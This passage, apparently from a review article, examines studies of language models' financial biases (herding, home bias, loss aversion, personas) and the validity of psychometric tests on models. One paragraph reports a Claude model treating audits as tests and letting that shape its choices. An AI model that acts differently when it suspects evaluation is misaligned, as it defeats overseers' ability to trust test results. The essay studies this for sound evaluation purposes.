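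| How the price moves | Price after two purchases | Value to a trader with a blue signal | Correct action | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully after each trade | 84.5 | 70 | Sell | 61% | 46% |
| Slowly | 57.9 | 68.6 | Buy | 97% | 51% |
| Not at all | 50 | 70 | Buy | Over 99% | – |

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational" and conclude that models are more rational than the professionals. But in the second and third versions, herding would have been more profitable in roughly a third of the models' decisions, and the models almost never herded. By the textbook standard of maximising expected payoff, not herding in those cases was a mistake.

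The models' written reasoning suggests why. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they valued the share at 70 or 30 based on the signal alone and ignored the earlier trades. In one session, an agent with a blue signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the share at 30, although the last four trades had all been sales. This resembles base rate neglect, with the record of trades as the base rate. It also explains why, in the first version, whenever models traded the same way on both signals, they went against the crowd.

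Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the prompt told the models when herding was optimal. With the slow-moving price, average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The increase measures what the models had lost by ignoring other traders. It provides little evidence about whether they could have worked out when to herd, because the prompt practically gave them the answer.

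The signals' colours also mattered. With white and blue, no model bought on bad news and sold on good, while the professionals did so in 3.4% of decisions in the first version. When red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All the models faced the same few sequences of values and signals, so the exact percentages could change with different sequences.

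These tests don't cover the danger that many investors will act alike because they consult the same model. The cascade experiment could not detect this, because the investors would not be copying each other. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) think AI agents' purchases will probably be more uniform than people's.

### Portfolio advice and home bias

Recommending a portfolio requires a view of the market and a judgement about the client. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in risk preferences, home country, views on sustainability, gender and investment experience. The models generally took the relevant characteristics into account, and larger models did so more. The study found no sign of discrimination by gender. The portfolios'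 past performance matched that of professionally managed benchmarks, but this can overstate a model's skill because its training text may describe which investments did well.

Some of the results were consistent with home bias, the tendency to hold too many shares from one's own country. In an earlier test of GPT-4, Fieberg and Hornuf had found home bias too, along with little response to how long the client planned to invest. A common measure is

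$$HB=1-\frac{\text{foreign share of the portfolio}}{\text{foreign share of the world market}}$$

Zero means the portfolio matches the world market, 1 means it is entirely domestic, and a negative number means it favours foreign shares.

A model can get a positive home-bias score even if it ignores the client's country. Suppose American shares make up 60% of the world market and German shares 2%, and a model recommends 80% American and 1% German shares to everybody. The score for an American client is 1 − 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, which is strong home bias. For a German client it is 1 − 0.99/0.98, or about −0.01. A test therefore needs clients from several countries. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed one portfolio problem in 21 countries, each time in the local language, and found nearly uniform advice, although the explanations mentioned local circumstances. The advice depended more on the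 model than on the country.

The bias can also reverse when "home" means the model's own country. Charles C.Y. Wang of Harvard Business School had ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assess about 5,000 Chinese companies. According to Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks*, ChatGPT forecast prices 12.5% higher than DeepSeek did, and its errors were 13% larger. The study's abstract, which Alpha Architect quotes, attributes this to negative Chinese news missing from ChatGPT's training data. Supplying that news in the prompt removed the gap, so the cause was missing information rather than a preference for foreign companies.

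The request can change the kind of portfolio a model recommends. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected share recommendations from several models every day as events unfolded, so the models could not use hindsight. The portfolios were poorly diversified and favoured large companies, recent winners and companies in the news. They did not earn significantly more than comparable shares. Favouring companies in the news looks like the human tendency to buy whatever catches their attention, but a model that must name individual shares cannot recommend an index fund.

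Models also differ in how much risk they recommend to the same person. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented clients, and the overall level of risk they chose differed significantly. Other weaknesses appear only over time. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes research in which models sensibly advised people to diversify and to take less risk as they aged, but often failed to adjust properly to unemployment and let portfolios drift from their intended mix.

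### What investors did with the advice

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied real investors, who, unlike simulated clients, can choose their own questions and ignore the answers. An American wealth-management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and the platform's records link investors' conversations to their trades. Baldinger compared investors' purchases before and after they began using the assistant, with investors who had not yet started as the comparison group.

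Adoption raised the share of purchases going into index funds by 7.6 percentage points, from roughly a third. It also reduced return loss, the expected return an investor gives up through poor diversification at a given level of risk. The average reduction was 0.43 percentage points, or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio, and the reduction for the least diversified investors was 1.01 points.

*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), an account by Baldinger's doctoral adviser, describes how this happened. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some would have bought anyway, and people who start using an assistant may already be changing their habits.

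A change to the assistant's standing instructions provides stronger evidence. In December 2025, the platform told the assistant to name specific investments more often, then reversed the instruction in January. The proportion of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds also rose by 8 points, then fell by 8 points.

An outcome measure like return loss reflects behaviour that no test question captures, such as which questions people ask and whether they follow the advice. It also expresses the result in money, so nobody has to decide whether an answer was "human-like". But it doesn't show what caused the result. The assistant could have reduced overconfidence in picking shares, or merely repeated a popular rule to people who had not heard it. Gupta suspects that the advice comes from online forums devoted to index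 investing. A single fund that holds the whole American share market received 54% of the recommendations. The fund is well diversified across companies, but an American who held nothing else would also show home bias.

### Agents trading real money

When a model trades by itself, the software around it may matter more than its own tendencies. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) analyses six months of trading by two groups of agents with real capital. A slider set how much the agents borrowed to trade, and their borrowing stayed the same while market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. One setting for how aggressively to trade accounted for 62% of liquidations, the forced closure of losing positions. A simple rule that closed each position at a preset gain or loss beat every policy that left the decision to the agents.

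Neither group could predict the direction of prices well enough to gain an edge, and leading models did not differ measurably in the quality of their decisions. Six months may be too short to reveal small differences. But the results are a good reason to test the complete system, including its settings, because a rule that fixes when to sell can prevent a disposition effect whatever the model's preferences.

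### Whether short questions predict behaviour

None of these studies tested whether a model's scores on Bini and colleagues' sixteen questions predict how it trades or advises. Nobody has tested whether a model's λ from hypothetical coin tosses predicts its disposition effect, or whether its answer about Jack the engineer predicts its use of other traders' information. Yee and Koh come closest, because they combined disposition scores with a market simulation. No study has linked scores on short questions to real clients' returns either.

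*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) assigned strong loss aversion to 16 agents and weak loss aversion to another 16, then tested whether the agents stuck with their trading style after losses in a simulated stock market, as the theory predicts for loss-averse investors. All four models showed the pattern to a significant degree, though DeepSeek showed it less than the others. Models can therefore act out a trait they are assigned, but the experiment doesn't show that a trait measured by questionnaire, without such instructions, carries over to a market.

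Llama 3 70B failed half of the belief questions in Bini and colleagues' tests. Yet in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment with a fully responsive price, it was one of the two models that most consistently followed their own signals, which was the correct strategy. One model is far too few to establish whether performance on the two tests is related.

The missing study would be inexpensive to run. A researcher could put the short questions to the fourteen models in Ouyang and Sui's markets and compare each model's scores with the size of the bubble in its market. With fourteen models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and with sixteen questions, one or two correlations could easily do so by chance. The researcher would therefore need to predict the relationships in advance and then confirm them on other models.

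## Checking that a score reflects a stable tendency and not recall or imitation

Short questions can predict how a model trades only if their scores reflect something stable in the model. Psychologists want a test to be reliable, meaning that it gives much the same score whenever nothing relevant has changed, and to have construct validity, meaning that it measures the trait it is named after. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms no matter who steps on it is reliable but not valid. Validity is especially hard to establish for language models because the test may have been in their training data.

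### Questions that models may have read

Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes test questions or discussion of them. Bini and colleagues used questions that textbooks and lecture notes have repeated for decades, usually with the answer. A model may therefore say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller because it has learned that reply, without comparing the probabilities. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a known sequence of tokens almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording hardly changes.

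Human-like answers raise the same doubt. Textbooks also report what most people chose, so a model that refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110 may be repeating a finding about people. Contamination could help explain Bini and colleagues' main result. Textbooks usually treat the common answer to the Linda problem as a mistake and give the correct one, but they present Problems 11 and 12 mainly as evidence of what people do. A model that repeated the most prominent answer each time would look rational about beliefs and human-like about preferences. This explanation is only a possibility, and Llama 3 70B's many wrong answers to the famous four-card question count against a simple version of it.

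Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model memorised it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests whether accuracy falls when the wording changes but the required knowledge stays the same, which would suggest memorisation. A tester can extend this idea into a series of checks.

| Check | What the tester changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Nothing | The answer varies from run to run |
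| Rewording and reordering | Phrasing or the order of the options | The choice follows a word or a position |
| New scenario | The story, names and numbers | The model solves only the famous version |
| Reversed answer | A fact that makes the stock answer wrong | The model gives the stock answer anyway |
| Second test of the trait | The whole task | The two scores are unrelated |
| Behaviour | A realistic job replaces the question | The score doesn't predict what the model does |

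### Repeating, rewording and reordering

Repeating a test shows how noisy a score is. GPT-4's narrow majority of rational answers on overprecision, for example, could easily disappear in another hundred runs. But a perfect record doesn't rule out contamination, because a memorised answer is also highly repeatable. The decision model Jev always got the original Linda question right and a new version of it wrong.

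Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested how small changes affected 17 models' answers to three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. These traits have little to do with finance, but the same checks apply directly to financial tests. For each change, Jung and colleagues measured the share of answers that stayed the same.

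Rewording made little difference, and most models were about as consistent as 150 American participants who answered both versions. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark also left at least three-quarters of most models' answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, where choosing at random from the six-point scale both times would keep about 17%. Averaging over both orders would cancel a preference for one end of the list, but the resulting score still wouldn't measure an attitude if the model has none.

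The order of the questions can also affect a score. In *DERELAB*, Gemma-4-MoE judged whether a conclusion still held and whether new information had strengthened or weakened it. When the two questions were swapped, a measure of bias on the strengthening-or-weakening question rose from practically zero to 0.26. The benchmark's main measure of confirmation bias was more robust.

### New stories with the same structure

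A new scenario tests whether a model can do more than recognise a famous text. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changed the stories in classic probability puzzles but kept the probabilities. Many models failed to apply the same reasoning to the new versions. Some stronger models recognised the original puzzles, so even success on a new version may depend partly on memory. This matters less when screening an adviser, because a model that remembers a method and applies it correctly to new facts is doing what a competent human adviser does.

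Unfamiliar material can also cause difficulties. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced names and other details in documents with fictitious ones. When the replacements changed the correct answer, every model did worse on the fictitious documents. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a fall of 6.0 percentage points to a rise of 1.5. A tester who invents a company to prevent recall can therefore expect some models to do worse for reasons unrelated to the bias being tested.

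Knipper and colleagues filled each of their 220 handwritten scenarios with 25 sets of specifics, such as different jobs and numbers, and wrote every resulting version at five levels of detail. Across 45 models and eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for the least biased model to 57.3% for the most biased. The table shows the average percentage of answers that did not count as biased. Overattribution means explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances could explain it.

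| Level of detail | Prospect theory | Representativeness | Overattribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: minimal question | 54 | 44 | 67 |
| 2: context and a clear task | 59 | 40 | 59 |
| 3: a list of subtasks | 60 | 50 | 52 |
| 4: a description of a good answer | 63 | 51 | 55 |
| 5: added background facts | 63 | 49 | 54 |

A model's score for a bias depends on how much the prompt explains, and more explanation doesn't always help. Prompts at levels 3 and 4 also often ask for objective, accurate or fair answers, so part of the improvement may come from that request rather than from the added detail. On prospect theory, though, more than half of the improvement had already appeared at level 2.

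The scoring is a more serious problem. In the example Knipper and colleagues give for representativeness, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Picking the person in dress trousers as the therapist counts as biased, because the researchers treat both people as equally likely to be the therapist. But with one person in each job, the base rates are equal, so this choice does not make the error of neglecting them. The clothes are the only evidence, and Bayes' rule favours the person in dress trousers as long as electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do.

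The study's prospect theory example offers a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average, with a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the certain amount counts as biased, although a cautious agent could make that choice under expected utility theory. The study calculates resistance to bias as 100% minus the share of biased replies, so an irrelevant reply counts as resistance. The 2.8 million responses make the estimates precise, but they can't correct a wrong scoring key.

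### Making the stock answer wrong

A stronger check changes a fact so that memory and reasoning lead to different answers. In the hospital question, the tester can replace "more days with over 60% boys" with "more days with between 40% and 60% boys". The share of boys varies less in large samples, so the correct answer becomes the larger hospital, which has about 315 such days a year, compared with 255 at the smaller one. A model that answers "the smaller hospital" has probably recalled the famous version.

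*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* includes a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that hides nothing. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the variant, the contestant should stay, so a model that answers as if it were the original will get it wrong. The study left this variant out of its comparison of scores because the changes also made the problem harder in other ways. A tester needs to control for that added difficulty, for example with an equally hard question that resembles no famous puzzle.

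*LastingBench* (2025) applies the idea to questions about documents. It rewrites each question to contradict the original, leaves the document unchanged, and counts how often a model still gives the original answer. Some of those answers may come from overlooking the changed words rather than from recall.

### Copying what people did

These checks can detect a memorised answer, but a model could still be imitating people when it gives a human-like answer to a new question. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human behaviour described in the prompt.

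The first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. Depending on the prompt, the models were told that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas or that they had the reverse preference. The models then chose between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the safe amount was also 10, so that favouring a currency cost nothing, the models in 37.5% of runs took it in the currency people preferred but not in the other one. When the safe amount was 5, the figure fell to 17.0%.

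In the next study, the prompt stated that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would choose the 12, so this preference isn't evidence that people like Tenits more. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference in every explanation it gave. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical, but the prompt also stated that people tended to treat the two currencies differently, which is some reason to make it.

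In the test of loss aversion, the models chose among coin tosses that would win them 6 dollars on tails and lose them between 2 and 7 dollars on heads. Before choosing, they read the results of a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss averse or gain seeking (giving gains more weight than losses). The stated number of participants was either 43 or 10,583.

| Fictitious participants | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
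|---|---|---|
| 43, loss averse | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583, loss averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43, gain seeking | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 10,583, gain seeking | 1.07 | 0.94 |

The size of the experiment made almost no difference, although it should matter to anyone using the results as evidence. If 60% of 43 people reject a bet, the 95% interval for the whole population is about 45% to 75%, so most people in the population might accept the bet. With 10,583 people, the interval is about two percentage points wide.

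Qwen may have copied the majority's answer to each bet, since its average λ in both experiments is almost exactly what copying would produce. In the loss-averse experiment, half of the participants accepted a possible loss of 3 dollars and most rejected a loss of 4. Someone who accepts 3 and rejects 4 has a λ between 1.5 and 2, with a midpoint of 1.75. In the gain-seeking experiment, most participants accepted a loss of 6 dollars and rejected a loss of 7, which gives a midpoint of 0.93. GPT-4o's averages moved in the same direction, but much less.

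Finally, the models read the abstracts of real meta-analyses of human loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after the one by Yechiam and Zeif, which reports almost none. The full text of Brown's paper raised λ less than its abstract did, to 1.52. Qwen's λ was 1.17 after Brown's abstract and 1.05 after Yechiam and Zeif's. Because the papers describe loss aversion as a bias, Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when models read it.

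The instructions weaken that conclusion. When the prompt included an abstract, it also instructed the models to answer using only the information provided. An abstract about loss aversion offers no guidance on whether to accept a bet beyond how the study's participants behaved, so answering as they would is a reasonable way to comply. The prompt without an abstract lacked this instruction, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 may partly reflect the instruction rather than the abstract. The gap between 1.79 and 1.04 is better evidence because both prompts included the instruction.

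The experiment also shows the effect of text in the prompt, not of text in the training data. GPT-4o's training data must have included a great deal about loss aversion, including the well-known estimate of 2.25, yet its λ was 1.09 without an abstract in the prompt. That is close to the 1.10 that a model would get on this list of bets if it maximised its expected winnings and declined the even bet. Training on the literature evidently did not make GPT-4o imitate the behaviour described there by default. The practical risk comes from prompts that describe human behaviour, including those that mention loss aversion to explain the test.

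### Personas as measuring instruments

Researchers can also deliberately exploit how readily a model follows descriptions. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) used persona prompts to produce biases of a chosen size, so that economists could put realistic investors into simulated markets. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku on eight biases. Each model played six kinds of investor, with 100 runs per persona and bias, giving 19,200 observations.

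The financial data were synthetic, to prevent recall. The assets had names such as "Asset X427", and their prices came from a random process matched to historical returns. A program that tried to tell these prices from real ones was right 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model could not have memorised the synthetic prices, but it could still have memorised the experiments. The loss aversion test, for example, used a very familiar question, which offered an even chance of winning some amount or losing 100 dollars.

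Yee and Koh set four conditions for a valid instrument:

1. A stronger persona must produce a stronger bias.
2. The range of values that personas can produce must include or approach the human value.
3. Repeated measurements must agree.
4. Results from different experiments must relate to each other as theory predicts.

They also rate each bias by its distance from a human benchmark:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{|\,\text{value with biased persona}-\text{human value}\,|}{\text{human value}}$$

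A gap below 20% earns a "strong" rating and a gap below 50% a "moderate" one. A separate test uses ten adversarial scenarios per bias, in which following the stereotype of the bias leads to the wrong answer. For example, an asset priced at 200 dollars has just gone bankrupt and would fetch 5 dollars in liquidation. A model passes if it values the asset at 10 dollars or less. Even a moderate rating requires a pass rate of 70%.

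| Bias and measure | Rational persona | Biased persona | Human value | Gap | Rating given | Adversarial pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 33% | Strong | 79–88% |
| Herding (share following the crowd) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 29% | Strong | 85–95% |
| Extrapolation (weight on the latest return) | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 47% | Strong | 72–81% |
| Anchoring (correlation with the anchor) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 56% | Strong | 8–18% |
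| Probability weighting (share choosing the lottery-like asset) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 14% | Moderate | 51–65% |
| Overconfidence (coverage of 80% ranges) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 54% | Directional | 58–71% |
| Representativeness (weight on story relative to accounts) | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.65 | 35% | Weak | 5–15% |
| Disposition ratio | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 87% | Weak | 65–88% |

Probability weighting is the only bias that meets the 20% rule, and it is rated below the four "strong" biases. Anchoring fails every check. Its gap is 56%, no model passed more than 18% of its adversarial scenarios, and even the rational persona's value is well above the human value.

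Overshooting may be harmless if a milder persona would bring λ down from 3.00 to 2.25. But Yee and Koh tested each persona at only one strength, so they have no evidence that a milder instruction produces a value in between. Their condition about stronger personas is untested for the same reason.

The λ values of 1.12 and 3.00 also come from GPT-4o mini alone. Averaged over the four models, λ rose from 1.42 to 2.64, which is within 20% of the human benchmark of 2.25, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 2.10. The case for loss aversion is therefore stronger than the headline figure suggests, provided that the benchmark is right, which researchers dispute.

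Yee and Koh's persona experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that models are naturally more rational than people, because its baseline is a persona that makes decisions using expected values and Bayesian updating. A model that follows this instruction will look rational whatever its default tendencies are. Testing the conclusion requires a prompt with no persona, and Yechiam and Tarabeih's prompt without an abstract is close to that. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with that prompt, similar to its 1.18 with the rational investor persona, so the conclusion may well be right for GPT-4o's loss aversion.

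The disposition ratio divides the rate of selling winners by the rate of selling losers, so an investor with no disposition effect scores 1. The baseline of 0.06 means that the model sold losers about 17 times as readily as winners, which is an extreme bias in the opposite direction, though Yee and Koh describe it as an effect near zero. The reversed bias remained strong with the biased persona.

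Some of the adversarial scenarios contain errors, which makes high pass rates on them hard to interpret. One describes a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and gives the shares' portion after a 30% rise in their value as 72%, when it should be 66%. Another requires the same choice in two supposedly equivalent versions of a gamble. The first is an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, and the second is a choice between a certain $100 and a "risk for $150". If the risk is an even chance of $150 or nothing, it is worth only $75 on average, so it is sensible to accept the first gamble and refuse the second.

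### Agreement between tests

To show that the results are stable, Yee and Koh report a correlation of 0.87 between GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 across the eight biases. But λ is above 1 for every model while most of the other measures are well below 1, so almost any two models will correlate highly. The same calculation on their baseline results gives a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which come from different companies.

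They also find that agents with a higher λ in gambles had a higher disposition ratio, with a correlation of 0.42. In people, such a link could suggest a shared trait. But a simulated agent retains nothing from one API call to the next, as Yee and Koh note, so if the two tests ran in separate calls, an agent's answers had only the model and the persona in common. A persona described as finding losses particularly painful could raise both scores and create the correlation by itself. Similarly, overconfidence and herding correlated at −0.31, but the instructions already oppose the two by having one persona trust its own ability to spot patterns and another value collective wisdom.

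*MindShift* (2025) makes a similar inference about a personality questionnaire. When a prompt strongly encouraged or discouraged a trait, large models' scores moved in the expected direction in 95–100% of cases, and *MindShift* takes this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid for models. The result shows that the models understood the questions and followed the prompt, but not that the questionnaire measures a trait they have when no prompt describes one.

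Comparing models without personas avoids this problem. Jung and colleagues found that models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. Two other correlations that psychologists would expect, involving moral values and sexism, were 0.43 and −0.37. With only 17 models, a correlation in either direction must be stronger than about 0.48 to be significant, or 0.41 if the researchers predicted its direction, as they did here. The pattern is encouraging, but a few unusual models could have produced it.

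### Prediction of behaviour

In the most important test, the scores in Jung's study did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks. To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to people who differed only in their stated race. For moral values, they had the models give advice on everyday dilemmas.

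Questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with this behaviour. On sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to have the best scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words such as "warm". Jung and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be cautious when asked directly about women, and that a request for a letter doesn't trigger this caution.

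Word counts are a crude measure of sexism, and each trait had only one practical task. Questions about gambles also differ from questionnaires because they require a choice, not an opinion. But a similar mismatch is possible, since a bet on a coin toss may prompt a model to calculate an expected value, while a client's worried message about a falling share may not.

Yee and Koh's evidence on behaviour comes from a simulated market in which no language model trades. Half of the traders follow a formula that predicts no change in the share's value, and the other half follow one that predicts a fraction θ of the latest change will continue. With θ set at 0.88, the value from GPT-4o mini's extrapolating persona, they report an average correlation of 0.18 between returns up to six months apart, compared with 0.14 in American share prices. With the human θ of 0.60, the correlation was 0.12, which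 is closer to the real figure. At best, this shows that traders who extrapolate can create momentum, wherever the value of θ comes from.

The equations in the paper don't actually produce momentum. If ε is the latest change in the share's true value, they imply that the change in price is proportional to

$$\left(1+\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\varepsilon_t-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

so the correlation between one price change and the next is

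$$-\frac{\tfrac{\theta}{2}\left(1+\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)}{\left(1+\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)^2}$$

With θ at 0.88, this is −0.28. The extrapolating traders immediately push the price too far, and it falls back in the next period. The positive correlations that Yee and Koh report must therefore come from something missing from their equations.

A model may also behave differently in a test than at work because it suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic figures that cheema quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.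 A question about urns and coloured balls is easy to recognise as a test. A tester can put the same choice inside an ordinary task, such as reviewing a client's portfolio, where the test is less obvious, and compare the answers.

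## Whether categories made for human minds describe a machine

A model might refuse an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 however the question is worded, and be just as cautious with a client's savings. Its score on a test of loss aversion would then be stable and useful for predicting its choices. Researchers would still disagree about whether to call the model loss averse, because economists made that category for people, who mind losing things.

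### Three views of a shared label

On the behavioural view, a bias is a pattern of answers, and any system that produces the pattern has the bias. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a participant in psychology experiments and gave it twelve classic problems. The model failed the original Linda question, got a base rate problem about taxis roughly right, and made the usual human mistake on a problem about two hospitals. Binz and Schulz described all twelve answers as human-like, a label that covered correct answers as well as common mistakes. Six were correct, and Bini and colleagues' scoring would have labelled those six "rational". On choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, including a framing effect and a preference for guaranteed outcomes.

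Bini and colleagues follow the same approach, and *CogBias* gives the most careful version of it. *CogBias* uses "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that resembles a human bias, and takes the underlying mechanisms to be fundamentally different. Bini and colleagues go further and suggest that treating a model as a participant can help explain how it reasons. But a pattern shared with humans isn't enough to show how a model reasons, because calculation, recall and imitation can all lead to the same answer.

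On the probe view, human tests are good at finding a model's faults, but their labels don't describe its psychology. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, would test models for anchoring and base rate neglect, but they deny that a machine's biases are literally human ones. They compare this to studying animals, where researchers can measure what a crow does without assuming that it thinks like a person. They argue that some human categories carry over with changes, while others need translation or are misleading. A translated category would be what Lin's review, *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls a "computational analog", which keeps the category's role in a theory but drops the assumption that the human mechanism is present.

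On the revalidation view, researchers shouldn't interpret a model's results on a human test until they have shown that the test works on models, and they may need to replace it. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares using human tests on models without this check to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. *Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs* (Benosman, 2025) proposes that researchers define the bias for chatbots, write at least ten items, have experts review them, then collect answers and check the statistics. Benosman tried this with three measures of racial bias, giving them to ChatGPT under 500 invented personalities. Scores on each measure were stable on retesting, with correlations of 0.86 to 1.00, but the correlation between measures was below 0.25. Either the measures don't capture a single trait,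 or explicit and implicit prejudice diverge in the model, as they often do in people.

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases* (Stella, Hills and Kenett, 2023), a reply to Binz and Schulz, adds that a list of human biases will miss errors that only machines make. In the University of Trento's *Interview with Massimo Stella*, Stella names two: "myopic overconfidence", or excessive confidence in one's own statements, and hallucination, the invention of facts. Behavioural finance already covers most of the first, so hallucination is the better example of a gap in its catalogue.

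### Loss aversion without a loss

Explanations of human loss aversion rely on real stakes, a reference point, and how a loss feels. A model answering a question about a coin toss has no money at stake and owns nothing, and it may not feel anything.

The lack of real stakes is the smallest problem with comparing models to people. The students whose choices produced the loss-aversion estimate of λ = 2.25 received a flat fee whatever they chose, so their losses were imaginary too. But they had experience of losing real money, while a model has only text about it.

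A model can have a reference point, but only from the text it receives. In Problems 11 and 12, the wording alone makes the same 1,500 dollars a gain or a loss, both for a model and for Kahneman and Tversky's participants. Outside the laboratory, however, human investors remember what they paid for their shares, and nobody can delete that memory. A model managing a portfolio has the purchase prices only if someone supplies them, so a developer could remove that reference point by deleting a column from a file.

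Feelings are the hardest part of the human explanation to replace when the decision maker is a machine. In people, the pain of a loss is supposed to explain why they turn down bets. The models Marks and Vollberg tested mostly rated gains as more intense than equal losses, yet in most cases their bets implied a λ slightly above 1, meaning that they gave losses slightly more weight than gains. The ratings therefore can't explain the choices.

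A similar puzzle arises with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that psychologists think leads people to bring their opinions into line with their actions. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT wrote an essay about Vladimir Putin, and its stated opinion of him then moved towards the essay's. The opinion moved much further when the essay appeared to be the model's own free choice. The behavioural explanation is dissonance, but the same result could occur without any discomfort. A program that continues text would tend to produce opinions that fit the essay's author, and someone who chose to write praise probably means it.

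In a model, loss aversion is reduced to the ratio of how strongly possible losses discourage betting to how strongly equal gains encourage it. The ratio is enough to warn a client that an adviser will turn down good bets, but it doesn't justify expecting everything else that goes with loss aversion in people. Economists value the idea because it links the refusal of small bets to high selling prices for possessions and to the high returns that investors demand on shares. Psychologists call such a set of expected connections a nomological network, and Sühr and colleagues want claims about models to be tested against one. One of the connections already fails in Qwen3-4B, which sets low selling prices.

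### When equal scores mean equal traits

Comparing a model's score with a human score requires measurement invariance. A test has this property if people and models with the same level of the trait would give the same answers, apart from chance. In symbols, if X is the score, t the trait and g the group,

$$P(X\le x\mid t,g)=P(X\le x\mid t)$$

for every score, trait level and group. A simple version treats the score as a straight line plus noise:

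$$X=a_g+b_g\,t+e$$

Here a is the score of someone with none of the trait, and b, the loading, is how much the score rises with the trait. Both must be the same in the two groups.

A hypothetical test offers 100 bets and counts refusals. A person who weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) refuses 20, and a person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) refuses 60. The model being tested often picks whichever answer sounds more careful, so it would refuse 60 with a λ of 1 and 70 with a λ of 2. If a person and the model both refuse 60, they get the same score even though only the person weighs losses more heavily than gains.

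*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models for this kind of distortion, using pairs of items that point in opposite directions. For example, the risky option is B in one lottery problem and A in another. A respondent that prefers risk picks B and then A, while one biased towards the letter B picks B both times. Personality questionnaires pair opposing statements in the same way, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

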